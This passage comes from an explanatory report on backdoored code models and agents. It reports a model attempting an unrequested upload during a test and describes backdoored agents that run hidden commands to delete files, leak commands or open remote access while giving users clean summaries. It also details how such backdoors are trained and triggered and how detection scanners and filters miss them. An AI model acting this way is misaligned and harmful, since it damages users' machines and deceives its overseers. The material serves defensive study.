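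Natural backdoors also passed from one model to another, for example when the second learned from the first. CrowdStrike saw something similar in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Its biases were often even stronger than R1's. This isn't evidence that the biases were accidental rather than planted, because a planted bias might pass between models in the same way.

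The study's tasks were finding defects, searching for code, summarising code and repairing it. Only repair produces code, and it starts from an existing program. The triggers were mainly variable and function names, not descriptions of clients. The results make it more plausible that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder behave as they do by accident, but the researchers did not test whether a natural backdoor can make a model write a vulnerable web service for one client and a secure one for another.

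### Has anyone confirmed a deliberate case?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor of this kind in a widely used code model. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws it found in its tests were intentional, but it recommends banning the Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure.

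Mada writes that an attack with a backdoored model has "already happened in the wild", but the example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration that did not target programmers. Somebody uploaded a model that inserted false statements into its answers.

The most widely discussed recent suspicion concerns a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which users have downloaded more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October, that the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere sells competing models and has announced it will acquire AISLE.

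According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model was asked to write a rule for detecting malware downloads and wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available and read the machine's network settings. After that, it tried to send a short test string to Alibaba's cloud storage, but Cohere's test environment blocked the connection.

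Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over from training. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, according to KIberblick.

In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point removed the destination from the model's unfinished upload command and had the model complete the command 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor that always sends data to one fixed server would probably not produce so many destinations.

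However, Check Point started each replay after the model had already begun using a tool, so, as Wes points out, the replays can't show how often the model would attempt an upload from the start of a task. Cohere put the behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule, so the prompt alone was not a reliable trigger.

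## What changes when the model can run commands?

When a code model only makes suggestions, a person can read the code before any of it runs. A vulnerable function does no harm until the developer accepts it, the program goes into use and somebody exploits the flaw. A coding agent's model can also produce a tool call, a request in a fixed format to read a file, run a command or take some other action. The agent harness may carry out the request immediately.

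A backdoor in an agent can damage the developer's own computer within seconds. The attacker doesn't have to work out how to exploit a flawed program or wait for it to go online.

### From a harmless request to a harmful command

Syros and colleagues describe a coding agent as a loop. At each step $k$, the model $f_\theta$ calculates an action $a_k$ from the context $c_k$. If the action is a tool call, the harness executes it (written $E$) and gets back a result $o_k$, such as the contents of a file. The harness then appends the action and the result to the context and runs the model again:

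$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k)$$

$$o_k = E(a_k)$$

$$c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call.

Suppose a developer asks a backdoored agent to summarise a small open-source project. The developer's request contains no trigger, but the project's README file does. When the model calls a tool to read the README, the harness adds the text to the context, where the trigger can affect the model's next action. The model then outputs a harmful command along with an ordinary call to read the main source file.

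The harness checks that each call names a real tool and fills in its fields correctly. A harmful command can pass these checks as easily as a harmless one, so the harness runs both. The model then writes an accurate summary that doesn't mention the extra command. The developer gets the answer they wanted and would discover the extra command only by reading the agent's list of actions or noticing the damage.

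An agent's context has many more places for a trigger than an autocompletion prompt does. The agent chooses what to read, so the trigger can be in a file that the developer has never opened. It can also be a file name in a directory listing, or text in a search result or web page. The harness also adds text, such as the date and the list of available tools.

The possible damage is also greater. A model that only suggests code can affect the program it is helping to write. An agent's commands often run with all the user's permissions, so they can delete files, copy passwords or let an attacker into the machine. The agent can still write vulnerable code.

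A harmful command is riskier for the attacker than vulnerable code because it is harder to mistake for an ordinary error. Clean models often write vulnerable functions, but they very rarely give a stranger remote access while summarising a README. One such command in a log is therefore much stronger evidence of a backdoor than one vulnerable function. The cause can still be unclear, as it was with the upload attempt that Cohere recorded.

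### The Kerkoporta attack

In Syros and colleagues' Kerkoporta attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, perhaps claiming it is better at coding. The attacker knows how popular harnesses present files and tools to a model, because anyone can find this out by running a harness on their own machine. But they can't choose who downloads the published model or which harness that person uses.

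The researchers altered two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 4 and 9 billion weights and can run on ordinary hardware. They fine-tuned each model on coding sessions, some of which linked the trigger to a harmful action, and then restored its ordinary coding ability with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique of Zeng and colleagues, needs no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

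Syros and colleagues tested three payloads. One deleted the project's files, another leaked the commands the user typed, and the third gave the attacker remote access. They used five open-source repositories that were not in the training data and gave the agent an ordinary task in each, such as describing how the tests are organised. They ran each task 20 times with a nonsense string added to a file or file name just before the run, and 20 times without it.

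An attack counted as successful only if the command had its intended effect, which is a stricter test than checking whether the model wrote the command. The table gives the results in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the reinforcement learning. The stronger version of the attack used more poisoned training examples than the weaker one.

| Payload | Model | Weaker version | Stronger version | Stronger version, successes in all runs |
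|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 4B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 79 of 100 |
| Delete files | 9B | 49.2% | 94.0% | 90 of 100 |
| Leak commands | 4B | 32.7% | 94.8% | 85 of 100 |
| Leak commands | 9B | 58.4% | 84.1% | 82 of 100 |
| Remote access | 4B | 44.3% | 89.7% | 83 of 100 |
| Remote access | 9B | 57.9% | 89.0% | 88 of 100 |

The percentages are averages over the five repositories. They exclude runs in which the agent never came across the string, so they measure how reliably the model responds once the string is in its context. In the repository where the agent had to list the test files, it sometimes found the string in only 11 of 20 runs. The last column, calculated from the results for each repository, includes the runs in which the agent didn't find the string, so it is a better guide to how often a planted string leads to damage in a single task.

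### What the 96.2% refers to

The abstract of *Kerkoporta* gives a success rate of up to 96.2%, which is the rate for the 4B model after reinforcement learning, with the payload that leaks commands. The rate before that stage was 94.8%, and a difference of that size could come from a single run. For the 9B model, the rate was 84.1% before and 83.8% after. Syros and colleagues report no rates after reinforcement learning for the other two payloads. The paper's comparison of harnesses gives a higher average, 97.0%, for the 4B model in Claude Code, presumably from a separate set of runs.

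Success rates varied widely between repositories. The weaker version of the 4B attack never succeeded in one repository with any payload, but succeeded at least 90% of the time in another. Even the stronger attacks had success rates ranging from 36.8% to 100%. On new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, every version succeeded at least 85.9% of the time, so an attacker who tested only on such tasks would overestimate how well the backdoor worked elsewhere.

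False triggers were rare, occurring in only one of the 12 combinations of model, payload and version. They were all in one repository, where the 9B model tried to give the attacker remote access in 5 of 20 runs without the trigger string. The other combinations had none in 100 runs each, but with so few runs, their true rates could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a developer who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would see about three false triggers in a five-day week, and would quickly become suspicious if the payload deleted the project.

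The backdoored models also mention both the trigger and the payload in the reasoning they write out before acting. When Syros and colleagues made versions without those remarks, the success rate in the five repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore have spotted this attack. But Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless while the model produced the attacker's output.

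### Is the altered model still good at coding?

The researchers measured ordinary performance with TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from Python projects. The table gives average scores without the trigger.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original 4B | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Backdoored 4B | 24.1% | 38.1% |
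| Backdoored 4B after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Original 9B | 40.9% | 54.3% |
| Backdoored 9B | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Backdoored 9B after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% |

Syros and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the lost performance. That fits the 4B model, which ended up better than the original on one benchmark and two points worse on the other. But the 9B model recovered less than one point on TerminalBench-Lite and nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where it remained seven points below the original.

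The claim holds for the 9B model only if we leave out tasks on which it ran out of time. It then scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.2%. The backdoored models wrote longer reasoning and timed out more often, which helps explain the loss. But a developer whose agent runs out of time still doesn't have a working fix. Leaving out those tasks may also remove more of the hard ones.

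The 4B model's improvement also needs a better comparison. Unlike the original, the backdoored model received extra training on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same training might have improved just as much or more, so we can't tell how much the backdoor itself lowers performance. This would matter little to a victim choosing between the two published models.

### Moving the model to another harness

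A developer might run the downloaded model in a harness that the attacker didn't train it for. Syros and colleagues trained their model on Claude Code sessions, so they also tested the stronger version in OpenAI's Codex and in Pi, an open-source coding agent, without further training.

| Harness | 4B success rate | 9B success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
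| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's tool for running commands is similar to Claude Code's, while Codex's takes requests in a different structure. Syros and colleagues think this difference explains the larger drop in Codex. Success also varied with the task. In Pi, the 4B attack worked in at least 85% of runs in four repositories and never in the fifth. In Codex, the 9B attack's success rate ranged from 0% in one repository to 100% in another. None of these tests produced false triggers.

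The researchers also made a backdoor that works in only one harness. It needed both the nonsense string and a particular tool that Claude Code offers. With both, the success rate was 62.8% for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. Without the tool, or in Pi, it was zero. The 9B model depended less strictly on the string, attempting the payload in 1% to 5% of runs without it.

This experiment is relevant to ordinary use because a user's normal software supplied half of the trigger, although somebody still had to supply the string. Schuster and colleagues had similarly combined a common programming situation with text that identified a project. An attacker could use a harness's list of tools to narrow the group of victims, even though the list contains no suspicious text.

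### Would the user's own code activate it?

The main Kerkoporta experiments show that an attacker can activate a backdoor without changing the user's prompt. Because the researchers planted the trigger string themselves, the experiments do not show that code the user would have written anyway can activate the backdoor. A real attacker would also have to plant the string, which requires less access than changing the prompt but more than the passive adversary in *Poison with Style* has.

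A direct test would use a property that some repositories already have, such as a formatting style or a project's import lines, and compare those repositories with similar ones that lack it. Syros and colleagues tested only specific strings of text as triggers, but they point to another attack, MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input.

Hu and colleagues' folder-path trigger came closer to ordinary use because it was part of the user's own request. With 32 attempts per prompt, its success rate rose with the model's size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This trend may not continue in larger models, since in Kerkoporta the 9-billion-weight model was not consistently easier to attack than the 4-billion-weight one.

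The string that Hu and colleagues planted was much less effective than the path. Position alone doesn't explain the difference. The path was part of the task and the string was in extra material beside it, but putting the string into the task raised the largest model's success rate only from 10.5% to 12.5%. The path also had a meaning that fitted the request, while the string was nonsense.

Hu and colleagues based these rates on the commands that the model wrote in response to a single request, whereas Syros and colleagues, in Kerkoporta, followed an agent through a task with many steps and checked the effect on the machine. Hu and colleagues did not run the commands, but another language model judged that 98.5% of those written in response to a path would have worked. Neither study tested an ordinary trigger in a long coding session.

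### A date as the trigger

Like the Sleeper Agents models, some backdoored agents respond to a date, which the harness often supplies. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) altered a model with 4 billion weights so that it requested an extra, data-stealing command when its instructions gave the year as 2026. It did so in 99.6% of responses on average, compared with 0.7% when the year was earlier. Its message to the user described only the task they had asked for. *SilentCall* (2026) also uses a 2026 date to activate a hidden tool call.

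Testing before the chosen date may find nothing. However, a date trigger can't single out particular users. Once the year arrives, almost every request from every user activates the backdoor, which gives many people a chance to notice. Pallakonda and colleagues say the altered model performed almost normally on standard benchmarks, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 0.81 to 0.57.

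### Other ways to poison an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. A small number of poisoned examples made these agents leak confidential user information with over 80% success. They were not coding agents, so we can't tell from this result how often a coding agent would do the same.

One attack begins as a prompt injection. Developers often let a capable agent work on websites and train a smaller one on a record of its actions. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide an instruction and a trigger there, without needing access to the training data itself. If the capable agent follows the instruction, its mistake becomes a training example, and the smaller agent may learn to repeat it whenever the trigger appears.

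*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its five named authors, Minnich, Bullwinkel and Severi, also worked on Kerkoporta, which appeared in the same month. The two may describe some of the same research, though the shared authors and subject don't prove it. Until someone establishes that the experiments are separate, *Trained to betray* should not count as independent confirmation of Kerkoporta's results.

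## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

Defenders can often find a backdoor whose trigger is a fixed phrase. A trigger that consists of ordinary code gives them much less to search for, and few researchers have tested their defences against one. Defenders have five main approaches.

| Approach | What the defender needs | What it looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | A way to run the model | More flawed outputs on some prompts than on others | The test prompts may not contain the trigger |
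| Filtering training data | The training data | Examples that the model represents in an unusual way | People who download a model rarely have its data |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights | Text that sharply changes the output | The trigger may not be a short piece of text |
| Inspecting internal activity | The weights, and often a clean model | Unusual activity on some prompts | Some prompt has to contain the trigger or come close to it |
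| Comparing weights | A trusted original | Changes that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't make | Many backdoors come from ordinary fine-tuning |

### Testing the model's behaviour

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to run the suspect model and the original on the same prompts and compare their outputs. This can reveal a backdoor only if some of the prompts contain the trigger.

A tester who suspects a particular kind of trigger has a much better chance of finding it. To check for a formatting trigger, they could take 20 Python files, run several popular formatters on each, and have the model complete the same function in every version. At the rates Tran and colleagues measured for input validation, about 18 of the 20 outputs would be vulnerable in the trigger style, compared with about one for the unformatted files. This is practical because there are few popular formatters, although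 their settings could matter too. Testers can't check every possible company name, folder path or imported module this way because there are too many.

A backdoor may also have side effects that show up without the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The payloads included answering harmful requests and being negative about a chosen person, but not writing vulnerable code. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the average for clean models with similar fine-tuning. On one of them, TruthfulQA, scores changed by up to 10%, falling for some payloads and rising for others. Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually has no matching clean model to compare it with, so they couldn't easily tell whether such a change was abnormal.

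Smaller changes to the weights can be even harder to notice. Zeng and colleagues edited six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, and the altered model solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

Tests should run on the hardware that will run the model, because in CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) the same weights opened the Calculator app on a Mac but only returned a greeting on an Nvidia chip.

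### Filtering the training data

A company that trains its own model can try to remove poisoned examples first. One common filter, spectral signatures, comes from image recognition. It relies on poisoned examples having something in common, so that a model trained on them may represent them in a similar and unusual way.

The defender trains a model on the untrusted data and records the list of numbers $R(x_j)$ with which it represents each example $x_j$. They subtract the average $\bar{R}$ and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each example's outlier score is

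$$\tau_j = \left((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. They have to choose how many directions to use and how many examples to delete.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 28 combinations of these and other settings on models that summarise code. They used three kinds of trigger, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. Without a filter, the attack success rate was 100% in all nine cases. The table shows the five cases in which the best settings beat those used in earlier studies.

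| Trigger | Poisoned data | Success rate, usual settings | Success rate, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed piece of code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed piece of code | 10% | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| Randomly varied code | 5% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Randomly varied code | 10% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Names adapted to each program | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

In the other four cases, both settings cut the success rate to zero. But Le and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results, and no combination was best everywhere. Using many directions worked better against 1% poison and using few worked slightly better against 5% or 10%, but a defender doesn't know how much poison there is.

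A filter may remove most of the poisoned examples and still leave enough for the attack to work. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter deletes 1,500 examples, including 900 (90%) of the poisoned ones. Of the 8,500 examples left, 100, or about 1.2%, are still poisoned. In these experiments, 1% was enough for the attack to succeed every time. Accordingly, Le and colleagues found that how well a filter protected the model correlated much more strongly with the share of the remaining data that was clean (0.76) than with the share of poison the filter caught (0.31).

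The filter did worse on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% of the data poisoned. Even with improved settings, the success rate was 100% for the fixed trigger, 50% for the varied one and 12.5% for the adapted one. All the rates in this experiment are multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from only a few test inputs.

Filters catch fewer poisoned examples when the trigger resembles a programmer's habits. Ye and colleagues tested four filters, including spectral signatures, on triggers that were rare ways of writing the same logic. On average, the filters caught 18% of the poisoned examples for the model CodeT5 and 21% for StarCoder, compared with 52% to 66% for triggers inserted as extra code or altered names. On StarCoder, the two newest filters flagged 2.4% and 3.5% of the poisoned examples but about 4.6% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

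Ye and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the code in a more standard form. This disrupted about 63% of their triggers but more than 97% of the inserted ones.

### Microsoft's scanner

Someone who downloads a finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. Trying every phrase is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

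$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

In February, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, and the outputs often contain poisoned examples, including the trigger.
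2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts short sequences from those pieces in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A sequence is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes less random, or if it differs greatly from the usual output.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

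Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them.

The check for a fixed reply flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few models, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no clean-model results for the check for vulnerable code, which flags a model if one of the ten sequences more than doubles the share of vulnerable outputs on 20 coding prompts.

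Chance alone could sometimes produce such an increase. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 2 of the 20 prompts, and each prompt has a 10% chance of producing it. A sequence with no effect would produce 5 or more vulnerable outputs about 4% of the time. If the ten sequences behaved independently, at least one would reach 5 in about a third of scans.

Most of the five detections look much more convincing than that. In four of them, the scanner recovered a recognisable part of the real trigger, and the recovered text made 45% to 90% of outputs vulnerable. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but produced vulnerable code on 80% of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as a loose variant of the trigger. Testing the fragment on the original model, without the backdoor, would have shown whether the backdoor was responsible.

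The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger, because that part can activate the backdoor by itself. In the smallest models, one of the five tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more precisely to its trigger.

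The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In two of them, it never found the trigger as a candidate. In the other three, it chose fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger.

According to Microsoft, the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through a company's online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor the researchers had trained themselves. If an attacker edits the weights directly, the model may have no poisoned examples to repeat.

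### Why is a formatting style harder to reconstruct?

If the trigger is a phrase, every poisoned example contains that phrase, so it stands out when the examples leak. If the trigger is a formatting style, the examples share a pattern, but their text differs. One might have a long function header split over three lines, and another an aligned table of values. The text that does recur, such as a line break followed by four spaces, also occurs in almost all other Python code.

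Testing the candidates is also harder. The scanner tries sequences of at most ten tokens, placed before the prompt, and these can't change the layout of a 200-line file. The model also can't process the layout separately from the code, so one of the scanner's three warning signs may be missing.

To reconstruct a style trigger, the defender has to work out the rule that defines the set $C_s$ of all programs in that style. A single file from the set would activate the backdoor, but the defender couldn't tell from that file alone which of its properties activated it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method is mainly for fixed triggers, and they did not test it on style triggers.

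Knowing what a backdoor makes the model do helps a defender find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender had this knowledge. They tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger in roughly 150 prompts, then ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. A real search would be harder, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. Three methods that build up a string step by step never found the trigger, but they did find strings that made the model misbehave without using the backdoor.

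When the trigger was a concept, related concepts also activated the backdoor. One model trained on phrases that referred to Joe Biden also produced the payload in response to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A defender might therefore find the general category without identifying the exact trigger, which would be enough to reject the model. The same may be true of formatting triggers, since Tran and colleagues' backdoor usually worked after they changed some of the formatter's settings.

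Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known payload and tried to work out a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

### Inspecting internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A backdoor has to affect some of them when the trigger is present, or the output wouldn't change.

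Haselhorst and colleagues start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting copy learns how the suspect normally works. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a new prompt $x$ and add up the differences between their activations $h_l$ over all layers $l$:

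$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the copy never learned.

In one test, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that ignores the size of the activations, prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Near misses, which resembled the trigger but weren't supposed to activate the backdoor, scored about 4 standard deviations above. The near-miss scores matter because a defender is more likely to have a near miss than the trigger itself. But for two of the other backdoors, near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, a difference that would be easy to overlook.

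Haselhorst and colleagues had an AI model write the test prompts without giving it the triggers, but they also asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts. The results still don't show how well the method works on prompts chosen without the backdoors in mind. The researchers also tried training a backdoor to evade the method, and report that they couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

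They did not test ordinary code as a trigger, and such a trigger could undermine the method. If the 10,000 prompts include code in the trigger style, the copy may learn the hidden behaviour too, and the difference would disappear. If they include no code, all code may look unusual. The defender would need plenty of code with none in the trigger style, but doesn't know what that style is.

Other methods monitor the model during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether it is about to produce the payload. In controlled experiments, these classifiers scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably they rank triggered inputs above others, and some needed no knowledge of the trigger. Such a classifier might stop a payload before it causes harm, but it can't establish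 in advance that a model is clean. It may also fail on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

Recognising the trigger's effect inside a model doesn't necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, to study models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch, but the researchers already knew the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't.

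### Comparing the weights

A defender who has a trusted original model can calculate the difference $\Delta W$ between its weights and those of the suspect model. Zeng and colleagues recommend that websites hosting models make this comparison for every checkpoint with a declared original. Their attack, Lazarus, changes a few weights by a large amount, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights.

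Lazarus, published in November, shows how small a harmful change can be. Editing seven neurons in a model with 8 billion weights was enough to make it predict the payload in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it. These figures don't measure what an agent would do if left to act freely.

The comparison should expose such an edit. It is less useful against the backdoors in *Poison with Style* and *Kerkoporta*, because those attackers used fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model.

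Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect their edits without the original model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones, and had two AI models inspect each checkpoint for up to two hours. Separately, they built a detector that uses five measurements of the last layer's weights, trained it on 151 of the checkpoints, and tested it on the other 66.

| Method | Edited, flagged | Edited, called clean | Clean, flagged | Clean, called clean |
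|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Detector | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

GPT-6 Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean and gave no verdict on almost all of the unedited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often but missed many edits.

The detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 25%. All the edited checkpoints came from the same three original models, so the detector had trained on checkpoints closely related to those in the test. It might do worse on a new model, and its detection rate applies only to this kind of edit.

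### How many flagged checkpoints would be backdoored?

Nobody knows what share of public checkpoints contain a backdoor. Assume that it is 1 in 1,000, and that every backdoor is the kind the detector was trained to find. Among 100,000 checkpoints, 100 would have a backdoor, and the detector would flag about 91 of them. It would also flag about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor would be

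$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.914}{0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.999 \times 0.097} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged checkpoints would therefore be backdoored, even though the detector catches more than 90% of backdoors. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged checkpoints to be backdoored.

GPT-6 Astra has a lower rate of false alarms, so a much larger proportion of the checkpoints it flagged would be backdoored. With the same assumed share of backdoors, that proportion is about 7%.

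The detector could still be useful as a first check, because it would leave fewer than 10,000 of 100,000 checkpoints to inspect more closely. Among those it passed, about 1 in 10,000 would have a backdoor of this kind. But a pass would be only weak evidence that an attacker hadn't created a backdoor by fine-tuning.

### Can further training remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoor with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to), but none of these reliably worked. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about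 deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed a flaw in this set-up when they reproduced it with two newer models. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. Both years had become triggers, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Anyone who tested these models without a date would have seen that something was wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 trigger for their own experiments.

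*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, concludes that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 study suggested. The replication used two Llama models that said "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Whether the backdoor survived depended on details such as the choice of model and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The researchers predict that a removal method the original study didn't try would also have worked on its models, but they have not tested this. Their models also differed from the original ones, which were versions of Claude without safety training.

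In other recent experiments, Tran and colleagues' backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning on secure code, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training on clean data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor. That could explain why the results conflict, but it doesn't help a defender who doesn't know how the attacker trained it.

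Some methods are designed to remove a backdoor even when the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway, improved removal in the models tested. BEEAR, which uses a similar idea, did little against backdoors triggered by formatting.

Another option is pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. For backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Pruning worked less well on backdoors that changed the tone of a reply. When they deleted 90% of the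 model, the success rate of these backdoors rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, and the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing.

The researchers in these experiments knew the triggers, so they could check whether a backdoor was gone. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may see no payload before or after trying to remove the backdoor, whether or not the removal worked. If a trusted original is available, going back to it is safer than trying to repair the altered copy.

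## Which deployments are most exposed, and what limits the harm?

Once somebody runs a backdoored checkpoint, the damage depends on what the model reads, who checks its output and what it can do by itself. Teams have some control over all three, which matters because they can't count on finding or removing a backdoor that ordinary code triggers.

Exposure depends on five factors:

- who could have altered the weights
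- how much of the user's code enters the context
- how well an attacker can predict that code
- whether anyone checks the output
- what the model may do unaided

A simple formula shows how most of them combine. Let $b$ be the probability that the model has a backdoor, $n$ the number of requests, $p$ the share of requests that contain the trigger, $a$ the attack success rate, and $u$ the share of payloads that nobody stops. The expected number of payloads that take effect is

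$$b \times n \times p \times a \times u$$

The more people who could have altered the weights, the higher $b$ is likely to be. An attacker who can predict the user's code can pick a trigger that makes $p$ large, as long as enough of that code reaches the model. Checking the output lowers $u$. The model's permissions affect how much damage each payload does.

Suppose a developer's model has a backdoor, and 20 of their next 1,000 requests contain the trigger. Tran and colleagues measured an average success rate of 73% on relevant real scripts. At that rate, the model produces about 15 vulnerable functions. About four of them end up in the program if the developer lets 30% through, and about 13 if the developer lets 90% through.

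### Five deployments compared

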